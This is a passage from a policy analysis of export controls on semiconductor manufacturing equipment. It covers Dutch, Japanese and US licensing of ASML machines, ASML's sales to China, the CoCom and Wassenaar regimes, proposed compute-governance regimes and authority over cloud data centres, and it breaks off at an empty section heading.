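The Dutch trade minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, on 8 March 2023 that the government was preparing national controls. Her letter, in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), refers to the strategic importance of semiconductors for future military and civilian uses and to the geopolitical context. CSIS had expected the government to rely on Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The government instead drew up a national control list. A later trade minister, Klever (2024), told parliament that a Dutch decree on strategic goods allows the minister to create such a list by ministerial regulation. A ministerial regulation needs no vote in parliament, which was convenient for a coalition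 with a thin majority.

From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export DUV machines of its NXT:2000 series and better. Listing a machine only obliges the exporter to apply for a licence, so the effect depends on the government's decisions, which it can reverse. Late in 2023 the government partly revoked a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML had already told its Chinese customers not to expect such machines from January 2024, and its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) said that the revocation affected a small number of those customers. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) put the price of each machine at €80 million to €90 million and reported that Bloomberg attributed the decision to American pressure.

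Klever's letter says the Dutch government informed affected companies about the scope and likely effects of the new measure before announcing it. Another record of the Tweede Kamer describes very close contact with business whenever Dutch export controls may affect Dutch firms. The American procedure can be more abrupt. The Department of Commerce brought its next large set of tool controls into force on 2 December 2024, before the comment period closed at the end of January 2025.

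### Spare parts and servicing

Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so a government that controls parts and engineers also has some control over machines already in China. By April 2024 Washington was urging the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing some of them, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China* later cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would let maintenance and spare parts licences for the best DUV machines lapse at the end of the year. Washington had reportedly threatened to halt the work unilaterally if the Netherlands and Japan did not end it.

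The Dutch foreign ministry then gave a milder account, reported in AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024). ASML needed a licence to provide spare parts and software updates for any machine on the Dutch list, including machines it had sold before they were listed, but the ministry indicated that it was not planning further limits on servicing. A licence requirement is much less restrictive than a ban, although refusing every application would have the same effect. The public statements do not show whether the government stopped the servicing or only required licences for it.

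American law also restricts who can service the tools. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* mentions limits on the support that "US persons" can provide for foreign-made equipment in advanced Chinese factories. This legal category includes American citizens wherever they work, so an American engineer at ASML may be unable to help with a machine that a Dutch colleague is allowed to repair.

### Who licenses the 1970i and the 1980i

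The first Dutch list left out two older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States restricted them on the grounds that they contained some American parts. The American rule applied only to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories, but it meant ASML faced separate American and Dutch licensing requirements. Members of the Dutch parliament raised concerns about national sovereignty.

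On 6 September 2024 Klever added the two ASML models to the Dutch control list. Sterling's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* describes this as recovering control from Washington. The American rule stops applying to a machine when the country that exports it has put it on its own control list. ASML referred to this provision when explaining the change, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. The Dutch could therefore regain the power to decide on these exports only by imposing a licence requirement that they had earlier chosen not to impose.

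Klever said she had acted "for our safety", because technological developments had made exports of these machines riskier. ASML expected no effect on its earnings, which suggests it expected the Dutch government to be about as strict as the US government had been. The Dutch government widened the list again from 1 April 2025. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) replaced the whole annex of controlled items and added the Dutch law on strategic services as a second legal basis.

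America's partners may also have influenced its controls. On the same day as Klever's decision, the American government published new controls that it described as consistent with those of its international partners. It did not say which partner had proposed which controls.

### The American rules of December 2024

By the end of 2024, the United States could control some foreign-made chipmaking tools even if they contained few American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American export controls to these tools through two rules. One covers certain advanced tools bound for China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of tools bound for particular companies that the bureau links to advanced Chinese chipmaking.

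Under either rule, a foreign tool can fall within American law if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. The bureau, which issues export licences for the Department of Commerce, presumes that every chip was made this way, because American equipment is so common in chip factories. An exporter must assume that a listed machine containing any electronics is covered unless it can show otherwise. ASML's EUV machine was not covered in 2019 because American parts made up less than 25% of its value, but the new test would cover almost every modern tool.

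The bureau then exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, without requiring their controls to match its own. It said their governments belonged to multilateral export control regimes and had the authority to control the most important tools. The list includes Bulgaria and Iceland but not Taiwan or South Korea, although CSIS had named South Korea as one of two countries that most needed to join the understanding.

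A country without a named exemption can escape the rule on advanced tools by adopting "equivalent" controls, which means putting the item on its own list and applying the same licence review policy as the United States. A government that listed a machine but approved sales that Washington would refuse would not qualify. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not have to accept this condition.

Despite the exemption, a Dutch or Japanese company may need an American licence to send certain tools from a warehouse or factory in a third country to one of the named Chinese companies. The bureau can also end the exemption whenever it wants, because it wrote the list of exempt countries and can amend it.

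### What each list covers

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 11 types in October 2022, with additions in 2023 and 2024 | 23 types from July 2023 | Items including NXT:2000 and better from September 2023, the 1970i and 1980i from September 2024, and others from April 2025 |
| Destinations | Mainly China and other countries under an American arms embargo | All, with a simpler procedure for 42 | All outside the EU |
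| Extra limits by factory or buyer | General-purpose tools for advanced factories, and a wide range of tools for named companies | None in the 2023 list | None in the national list |
| Who decides | Bureau of Industry and Security | METI | Trade minister |

Japan and the United States divide equipment into categories differently, so Japan's 23 types do not mean that its controls are twice as broad as the first American list. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* counts 11 types for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Fifteen of the 23 are for deposition, etching and inspection, fields in which American companies are especially strong. This fits the promise not to replace American tools, and it suggests that protecting American firms from Japanese competition in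 China was a large part of what Washington obtained.

The important difference, shown in the third row, is that the Japanese and Dutch lists restrict specific machines, while the American rules also restrict sales based on the factory that will use them. If a Chinese plant makes 14-nanometre chips, an American company cannot sell it even general-purpose equipment, but a Japanese company can sell it a similar tool that is not on METI's list, unless some other rule forbids the sale. The bureau said it issued the December 2024 rules because Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign tools. But it exempted the countries where most of the other leading toolmakers are based, so the rules left much of this gap open.

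### Sales to China since the controls

The US House of Representatives' select committee on China has made the best-known attempt to measure the gap. In late 2024 it asked Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron for data on their sales to China, which led to an exchange in the Dutch parliament (Dassen and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*). The committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the toolmakers' combined sales. It found that differences between the three countries' rules had let non-American toolmakers supply some Chinese companies that American ones could not.

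These purchases were legal, and the total includes equipment for older kinds of chips, which the three governments had mostly decided not to restrict. The total therefore shows that the controls did not stop China from expanding its chip industry as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they achieved their stated aim of slowing the production of advanced chips.

China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch licence requirement began, according to company figures in Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). Chinese companies had been buying tools as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, according to CSIS, but Caixin's headline attributes the surge to a backlog of earlier orders. In either case, many machines reached China in the months between the American rules and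 the Dutch ones.

The later annual figures are in the table. The amounts in euros follow from the shares and total sales in ASML's annual report.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's total sales | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion |
| China's share | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Sales to China | about €10.2 billion | about €9.5 billion |
| Taiwan's share | 15.4% | 25.5% |
| Sales to Taiwan | about €4.4 billion | about €8.3 billion |

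Most of the drop in China's share came from growth in sales elsewhere. If ASML had sold China the same €10.2 billion in 2025, China's share would still have fallen to about 31%, so lower sales to China account for only about two of the seven percentage points.

Sales by machine type also make it unlikely that the controls were the main cause. Sales of immersion machines, the type of DUV machine that the Dutch licences restrict, rose by €0.6 billion across all customers in 2025. Sales of older types of DUV machine, which the Dutch controls did not target, fell by about €1.4 billion. ASML's report does not break these figures down by country, so they are not conclusive, but they fit better with Chinese factories having stocked up on older equipment than with many licence refusals.

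China's share of ASML's sales fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Caixin's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) links the fall to American controls. However, according to TrendForce, ASML had forecast a share of around 20% for the year, in line with China's part of its order backlog, and the summary of the Caixin article shows South Korea's share doubling to 45% in the same quarter. Quarterly shares also vary widely because ASML sells only a few hundred machines a year. The quarterly figures seem to exclude servicing. On that basis, China's share for 2025 was 33%, not the 29.1% in the annual report, so the fall from the 2025 level was about 14 percentage points rather than 10.

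### How much choice the allies had

The delays are good evidence that the allies had a say. Japan's controls began more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls nearly eleven months after, while ASML's sales to China soared. Washington is unlikely to have chosen that schedule. The Dutch also left the 1970i and 1980i off their list for almost a year after the Americans had restricted them, and publicly denied planning the tougher limits on servicing that Washington reportedly wanted. In September 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected the Dutch government to resist further American demands, which he thought were increasingly driven by economic motives.

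There is no clear case in which holding out changed the final result. When the Dutch did not restrict the two older machines, the United States did, and the Dutch eventually followed. On servicing, Washington reportedly threatened to act alone. A government in this position can choose only between its own licence requirement and another government's. The dispute over the two older machines closely resembles the earlier bargaining example, in which Washington could act alone, but with some loss to itself.

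American pressure does not rule out that the Dutch and Japanese governments also believed in the controls. Dutch ministers have consistently presented the controls as their own judgement about security, and China's support for Russia in the war in Ukraine gave the Netherlands its own reason to worry about exports to China. Japan likewise presented its rules as a contribution to international peace and security. These statements are weak evidence, since a government that had given in to an ally would probably say the same. But the Dutch refusal to license the EUV machine in 2019 and the understanding of January 2023 came before Washington had a legal means to compel them. Both are easier to explain by persuasion, shared concerns and general dependence on the United States than by a specific legal threat. From October 2023 the legal threat was real, so the case for free consent after that date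 is weaker.

When a member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the American authorities had promised anything in exchange for closing such an important market, the minister declined to discuss talks with foreign partners, citing confidentiality, according to a Tweede Kamer record from 2024–2025. So even the input legitimacy that the controls might draw from Dutch democracy is weak, because the representatives who are supposed to hold the minister to account do not know the terms.

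Even if the Dutch and Japanese governments had a real say in the controls, buyers of chipmaking tools gain little from it. The two governments used their influence to limit the cost to their own exporters, and where they delayed or drew a narrower list, Chinese customers benefited for a while. But neither government obtained a promise that Washington would refrain from restricting American tools without their agreement, and the known terms of the understanding only add to the sales that governments refuse.

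The MATCH Act would further reduce the allies' freedom to set their own controls. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), which contains a Dutch MP's questions from April and the trade minister's reply from May, describes the act as a proposal by Republicans and Democrats in the House of Representatives. The December 2024 rules exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had the authority to control the tools. The bill would press both countries to use that authority as Congress wanted.

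## Export control regimes from CoCom to Wassenaar and after

American, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed privately on their controls on chipmaking tools, partly because the established regime for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, could not act. Wassenaar replaced a stricter regime, CoCom, in the 1990s. The main difference is that CoCom let one member block another's sale and Wassenaar does not, which matters to anyone who hopes to spread power over compute.

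### CoCom and the single objection

The United States and six West European states founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in November 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. By 1989 its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Each member carried out the committee's decisions under its own export law. Delegates met in Paris, in offices belonging to the American embassy, and at first their governments kept even the committee's existence secret.

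CoCom had separate lists for arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list included computers and chipmaking equipment, so CoCom was controlling compute decades before the term came into use. The lists were confidential, but governments published national versions so exporters would know when they needed a licence. Adding or removing an item required unanimous agreement.

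A government could license the less sensitive industrial items itself and report the sale afterwards. For the rest, it had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. The British computer maker ICL needed an exception to sell two large computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The United States delayed the sale, then agreed to it in 1971 on condition of safeguards against military use.

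In the late 1970s CoCom's 15 members submitted about a thousand requests a year, and most succeeded. Any of the other 14 members could veto a request, so members must have used their vetoes sparingly. If each had objected independently to 5% of requests, more than half would have failed (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

One CoCom member could block a large part of the others' trade by withholding its consent. The objections usually came from the United States, and European firms complained about how long the US government took to review their requests. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it adopted a general policy of opposing exceptions for the Soviet Union, which lasted until 1989.

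The veto also applied to American exports. During the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, and its allies could have refused them. But CoCom's rules did not allow its allies to make the United States sell, or to prevent it from controlling more than the common lists required.

A dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 exposed this limit. The equipment was not on CoCom's lists, and the European allies wanted the pipeline built. The Reagan administration had already barred American companies from supplying it, and in June extended the ban to their subsidiaries abroad and to European firms that made turbines under American licences. The allies' seats in CoCom gave them no way to prevent this, but the British and French governments ordered their companies to honour their contracts. Washington penalised several of the firms, but the allies' open defiance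 led it to lift the measures in November after talks with them.

The allies had more success in limiting which exports they themselves had to refuse. During the Korean War, members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain later wanted to end the difference but could not get unanimous agreement, so it dropped the extra controls on its own in May 1957. Most other members followed. The British decision widened China's choice of suppliers, but the United States kept its full embargo on China until the early 1970s.

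### Toshiba, Kongsberg and American retaliation

CoCom had no inspectors, so members had to trust each other's licensing officials, who relied heavily on what exporters told them. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, shipped eight large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controllers. The machines could shape ship propellers with great precision, and CoCom's rules banned their sale to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine had obtained its licence by describing them as a simpler model that the rules allowed.

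CoCom learned of the fraud when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to its chairman in December 1985. The chairman passed the allegation to Tokyo. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and reported no violation. They reopened the matter only after the United States produced more evidence, and Japanese police made arrests in May 1987. A Tokyo court fined the company two million yen, a tiny fraction of what it had earned from the sale, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences.

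American officials said that the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which the US Navy would have to spend billions of dollars to track. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is doubtful how much the machines contributed. Several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban products from the whole Toshiba group.

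The law Congress finally passed in 1988 was milder. For three years it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and it barred the American government from buying from the two parent companies, with exceptions. American electronics firms that depended on Toshiba components had lobbied against a wider ban. The act also required the president to impose similar penalties on foreign companies that seriously violated CoCom's controls in future.

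Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. The American threat was probably more effective than anything CoCom could have done. It also meant that the committee's strongest member judged other members' companies and punished them by restricting access to its own market. No other member had a market large enough to do the same to an American firm, so a system enforced this way would have been unequal even if every vote had counted the same.

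Similarly, a joint body in the chip industry that allocated licences by vote, but left enforcement to whichever member could do the most damage, would still depend on Washington in practice. The lobbying over Toshiba is more encouraging for smaller suppliers. American chipmakers need ASML's machines at least as much as American computer makers needed Toshiba's components, so Congress would have to consider the chipmakers before it punished ASML severely.

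### What Wassenaar's members promise each other

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members wanted a successor that would include Russia and other former adversaries, partly to discourage them from selling arms to countries such as Iran. Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 and named it after the Dutch town where they negotiated it. Like CoCom, it is not based on a treaty. It now has 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine, South Korea, Turkey and India, and a small secretariat in Vienna.

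Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep a list of arms and a list of dual-use goods, and require export licences for everything on either. They add or remove items by consensus. The founding document makes the decision to grant a licence "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so no member can block another's export. American negotiators had wanted at least advance notice of sensitive sales, but other governments refused.

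The Wassenaar Arrangement retains only an exchange of information. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member reports each refusal to the others within 60 days. Another member may still approve the sale. If it approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of the refusal, it is supposed to notify the others within 60 days, but the goods may have shipped by then. The rule deters governments that would be embarrassed to be seen profiting from another member's restraint, but it does little to stop a government that disagrees with the refusal.

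Wassenaar restrains the United States less than CoCom did. The allies can no longer veto American exports, and the United States can still control whatever else it likes because the common list is only a minimum. The smaller members, in turn, gained freedom from the American veto. Under Wassenaar's rules, the Netherlands can license the export of a listed machine without Washington's approval, though American law may still require it.

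### A chip-tool control goes to Vienna

Suppose the Dutch government had tried in 2023 to put ASML's immersion DUV machines on the Wassenaar list, and not just on its own. The common list already covered lithography machines that passed either of two tests. One was a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The other was the ability to print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, according to this formula:

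smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so they easily meet the first test. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they fail that test, which requires a shorter wavelength than 193. Their numerical aperture is 1.35, so the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, and they fail the second test as well. In practice, chipmakers print much finer features with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, which the formula does not account for. In 2023, the United States changed the constant in its national rules from 0.35 to 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres for the same machine.

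Dutch officials could have sought a similar result in Vienna by proposing to raise the limit from 45 to 51 nanometres. They would have submitted the text early in the year to the Experts Group, where technical specialists from every member examine proposals over several meetings. The specialists ask whether the item matters to military capability, whether buyers can get it from non-members, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether the text is clear enough for a customs officer to apply. The immersion machines would have done fairly well on all of these, since only ASML and Nikon made good ones. Some members might have objected that factories also use the machines to make ordinary chips for cars and phones.

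The proposal would then have gone to the annual plenary in December, where a single objection is enough to defeat it. Russia had strong reasons to object. Its industry was under Western sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine, it depended increasingly on chips from China, and a control aimed at Chinese factories would have hurt its main supplier. The other members could not have outvoted or expelled Russia, because the founding document has no procedure for expulsion and changing the rules also requires consensus.

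The system still worked in December 2021, two months before the invasion, when the members, including Russia, agreed to control software for designing an advanced type of transistor known as gate-all-around. The United States put that decision into force in August 2022 and the European Union in January 2023. Even an uncontested control therefore took a year of negotiation and then another eight to thirteen months after the vote to reach national law, which is slow for an industry that releases new AI chips about every year.

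Russia is the immediate obstacle to consensus, but the number of members is another. Suppose each of 42 members would accept a given proposal with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept it is 0.98⁴², or about 0.43. Without Russia it is 0.44. If the rule allowed one member to dissent, it would rise to about 0.80, and in a group of six that kept the consensus rule it would be 0.89. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because diplomats trade concessions until objections disappear, but they suggest why people who want faster decisions tend to ask for a smaller group, and not just for the same one without Russia.

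Even if Russia had agreed, the effect would have been modest. Each member would have had to require a licence for immersion machines, but could still have granted one for every Chinese factory that applied. The Dutch list of 2023 imposed the same requirement on the only European company concerned, and Japan's list imposed it on Nikon. Since only two countries make these machines, agreement among all 42 members would have added little beyond a warning to any member whose firms might enter the market later.

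### Taiwan and China outside the room

Taiwan is not a member of Wassenaar, because most members do not recognise it as a state. It bases its control list largely on the EU's, which draws on Wassenaar's, so it has no vote on the rules it follows, although it makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. This does little harm while its interests match those of the members. But if they adopted a control on finished AI chips that TSMC thought unworkable, Taiwanese officials could not object or explain the problem in the Experts Group. Taiwan also receives none of the members' confidential reports on refusals, unless a member passes them on, so its officials may not know that Japan, for example, has already refused a buyer.

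*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points to a way round the problem of Taiwan's recognition. Taiwan is outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Similarly, Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a label that avoids the question of statehood. Both arrangements needed Beijing's tolerance, which a regime that withheld chipmaking tools from China would be unlikely to get.

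China's absence matters for different reasons, because China is both the main target of the chip controls and a supplier. As the target, it has not consented to the rules in any sense. As a supplier, it has toolmakers that already sell etching and deposition equipment to Chinese factories. Once they can offer buyers elsewhere a good substitute for a controlled item, that item will fail Wassenaar's test of foreign availability, and buyers will be able to get the substitute even if all 42 members refuse to sell. Admitting China would solve this but create a worse problem for supporters of the controls, because China would then have the same veto as Russia.

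The Wassenaar Arrangement's membership has other, smaller gaps. Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which all help make or trade chips, are not members, but each has its own export control laws. Cyprus is the only EU country outside the arrangement, because Turkey objects to its membership.

### Parallel lists

With agreement at Wassenaar blocked, other members began to adopt the missing controls individually. Spain acted in 2023, and Britain, France, Canada and others followed in 2024. Their lists cover some chipmaking tools and other new technologies, and parts of the wording are identical. Five of them control quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, a threshold they are very unlikely to have chosen independently. Officials sometimes call this method "Wassenaar minus one". Specialists draft a text as they would for the plenary, Russia's objection keeps it off the common list, and willing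 governments enact it anyway.

This is quicker than Wassenaar and has fewer safeguards. A government that dislikes a control can leave it out of its own law, which protects its exporters. But nobody has to publish the common text, record who proposed it or explain the threshold. A buyer in India or Brazil therefore sees several countries introduce the same restriction within months and has no body to complain to.

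The American government added an incentive for other countries to match its controls in September 2024, on the day the Netherlands took over licensing for two older ASML models. It introduced controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and related technology, together with a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. American companies can ship a listed item without a licence to any country that the Department of Commerce judges to have adopted an equivalent control on that item. The department keeps a table of eligible countries and items, which it can change at any time. Eligible countries get easier access to American goods, and their companies avoid some paperwork.

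In CoCom's last decade, the United States made a similar offer to countries outside the group, such as Switzerland, Finland and Singapore. Under section 5(k) of its export law at the time, they got easier licensing if they adopted comparable controls. They followed CoCom's rules without a vote on them. The 2024 exception offers much the same bargain to America's closest allies. Japan and Britain, which could once have vetoed an American sale in CoCom, now qualify for the exception when the United States finds that their rules match its own.

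The European Union turned some of the national lists into EU-wide law in 2025. In September the European Commission updated the list in the EU's dual-use regulation, and the change took effect in November. Besides the usual items agreed in the regimes, the update added quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking and chip-testing equipment and some advanced chips. The Commission explained that member states had committed to these controls in the regimes, even though other participants had blocked their formal adoption. The regulation allows the Commission to update the list to reflect such commitments, and the Commission interpreted that power broadly.

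Exporters in all 27 EU member states, including Cyprus, now need licences for these goods. A company can no longer avoid the requirement by exporting from a member state that has no national list. The update also gives European governments a common position to defend if the United States asks for more controls. Each government still decides on its own licences, so the Netherlands could approve a sale that Germany would refuse.

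### Designs for a regime of chip suppliers

Many people have concluded that the supplier states need a regime of their own. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the US Department of Commerce under President Obama, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, argued for one in 2022. They objected both to Russia's veto and to the existing regimes' focus on weapons. Several allies have export laws that depend on those regimes, so their governments struggle to control a technology for broader strategic reasons. Wolf and Weinstein argued that a small group of technologically advanced democracies could agree on wider purposes and change their laws to match.

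*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes export controls as one of several means of enabling governments to halt dangerously large training runs. A Global AI Oversight Council would define which chips to control by speed, memory bandwidth and the rate at which chips exchange data. It would also sort buyers into classes and coordinate limits on how many chips each could have. National agencies would issue the licences and tell each other about refusals, as they do under Wassenaar, but the regime would add inspections of large buyers and penalties for those whose chips turned up in the wrong place.

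Quotas for buyers would be a large change because under CoCom and Wassenaar, governments judge whether a particular sale is acceptable, while a quota also limits how much an acceptable buyer may have. The council would become something like a rationing board, and governments would have a reason to fight over the classes. A country in the second class would want to know why, but the evidence against it might be secret.

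Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could convene the council. The G7 includes the United States, Japan and Germany but not the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, where ASML, SK Hynix and TSMC are based. The OECD includes the Netherlands and South Korea but not Taiwan, and its members are mostly rich countries. The United Nations would give countries that buy chips a voice and bring back Russia and China, but it also excludes Taiwan. The paper proposes that a working group from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU define the controlled chips, which would match the makeup of the industry more closely.

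*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites CoCom as a precedent and would in effect revive its veto, but with China as a member. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, but every transfer of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the consensus of an executive council that initially includes only the United States and China. Council members would judge whether the buyer might divert the tools or withdraw from the agreement. Countries outside the agreement could expect to be refused both chips and tools.

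Under this rule, the Dutch government would have no vote on ASML's exports unless the council admitted it, which the draft's explanatory notes treat as possible for states with particular leverage. Taiwan, as a non-member, would face a presumption of refusal, so TSMC might be unable to replace its machines without a special arrangement that Beijing could veto. The drafters would like Taiwan to accept the agreement's principles, as it does those of the nuclear treaty, but Taiwan would then take on obligations without having a seat on the council.

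The table compares who could stop what under each arrangement.

| | Who can stop a member from exporting a listed chipmaking tool | Who can stop a member from refusing to export | Position of the targeted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Any member, for items that needed an exception | Nobody | Excluded |
| Wassenaar | Its own government | Nobody | Russia is a member, China is not |
| Parallel national lists | Its own government, and Washington where American law applies | Nobody | Excluded |
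| Draft treaty | The United States or China | Nobody | China has a veto, non-members have no vote |

The third column of the table is the same in every row. A new regime meant to restrain Washington would have to change that entry, and the usual proposals do not. A common proposal is a "no undercut" rule, under which a member may not approve a sale that another member has refused, or must at least consult that member first. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both have such practices. In a chip regime, the rule would stop Nikon from taking an order that the Dutch government had told ASML to decline. It would also extend every American refusal to all the other members, and the United States refuses sales most often.

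To protect buyers, members might agree not to apply their export laws to goods made in another member's territory without that government's consent, which would end disputes like the one over the gas pipeline. They might go further and let a buyer purchase from any member willing to sell, provided that member had heard the others' evidence. The United States would give up a great deal under either rule. In exchange, it could ask for something it cannot easily get alone, such as the Dutch and Japanese governments refusing sales of chipmaking machines based on the factory that will use them, not just the model.

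*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that a small group of aligned countries can make decisions more easily but may struggle to recruit others later. It suggests that responding to urgent risks may still require starting with a small group. Recruiting later would be harder for a group that controls chip supply than for one that sets safety standards, because the countries it would most like to recruit include those it has been refusing to supply. China in particular would have built its own chip industry in the meantime, partly in response to the controls.

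How far export controls drive China's pursuit of self-sufficiency is disputed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports the worry that the American rules of 2022 came too early, and that it would have been wiser to keep China dependent on supply chains run by democracies. It also cites the reply that China was seeking independence long before 2022. Both views can be true. A regime that closed the remaining gaps between suppliers would make Chinese substitutes more profitable but also harder to develop, since Chinese toolmakers buy foreign parts too. The added difficulty would probably outweigh the added profit at first, then fade as those toolmakers learn.

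The legal basis is the hardest part to get right. CoCom operated for 45 years without a treaty, and a new regime that only set minimum controls could do the same, with each member acting under national law. A promise by the United States not to act alone would be harder to make binding. An informal promise would last until a president or Congress changed course. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and even then American courts would apply a later act of Congress that conflicted with it. Other members could protest that the United States had broken international law, but their companies would still face the American penalties.

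None of these designs had become a regime by early December 2026. The founding declaration of Pax Silica, the supply-chain pact, gives members no vote on one another's licences, and Congress was still considering the MATCH Act. When Britain disagreed with Washington about trade with China in 1957, it could simply drop the controls. If the Dutch government did the same under the MATCH Act, ASML would become subject to American restrictions after the bill's 150-day period ended.

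## Joint rules for cloud computing and large data centres

CoCom and Wassenaar dealt with goods that cross a border, where an exporter needs a licence and customs officers can inspect the shipment. A company that rents AI chips in the cloud receives no shipment. It uploads its data to a data centre, often in another country, and downloads the results. Until November 2026, data centres in South-East Asia could legally let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent use advanced chips that American rules barred from sale in China, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

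A cloud operator can end a customer's access at any time. A government that licenses the sale of a chip can hardly take it back, but one that approves a cloud customer can withdraw the approval the next day. Approving a dangerous customer by mistake therefore does less harm than wrongly licensing a sale, which in the earlier voting example is a reason to require more states to agree before denying anyone. Withdrawal can still come too late, because a customer that has finished training a model can download it and leave. Cutting off a harmless customer also does more damage than refusing it a sale, since a bank or hospital may already depend on the rented chips.

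One jurisdiction's sanctions have already interrupted ordinary cloud services in another. In July 2025 the American company Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had sanctioned Nayara. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

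### Three governments with authority over one data centre

In work at Oxford University on who controls AI compute, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu distinguish three sources of authority over a data centre: the state where it stands, the home state of its operator, and the home state of its chip supplier.

| Government | What it can do | When customers feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Inspect the site, demand records, order the operator to stop | At once |
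| Operator's home state | Order the company to close an account or hand over data, even abroad | At once |
| Chip supplier's home state | Refuse new chips, or attach conditions to their use | When the operator needs more chips, or sooner if it fears penalties |

The state that hosts a data centre and the operator's home state can issue conflicting orders. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, gives the example of the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 because American authorities had struggled to get data that American companies stored abroad. The host state's privacy law may forbid a disclosure that the home state demands.

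To find out which states have each kind of authority, the Oxford researchers examined what nine large cloud companies offered at the end of 2024, and where. Three of the companies were American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Only 32 countries had a computing hub with AI chips. The American companies operated 87 hubs, about two-thirds of the total, while the Chinese companies operated 39 and the European companies six. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

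The count gives a small hub the same weight as a giant campus, and it leaves out private data centres, specialist AI clouds and operators based elsewhere, such as in the Gulf. It is also two years old, and Malaysia and the Gulf states have built a great deal since. These faults probably don't change the broad pattern, in which some thirty governments had authority as hosts, but authority over operators belonged mostly to the United States and China, and authority over chips mostly to the United States. An earlier study by the same researchers separated countries whose cloud chips were suited to training advanced models from those whose chips were mainly good for running them. Host states in the second group have less bargaining power.

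### The AI Diffusion Rule

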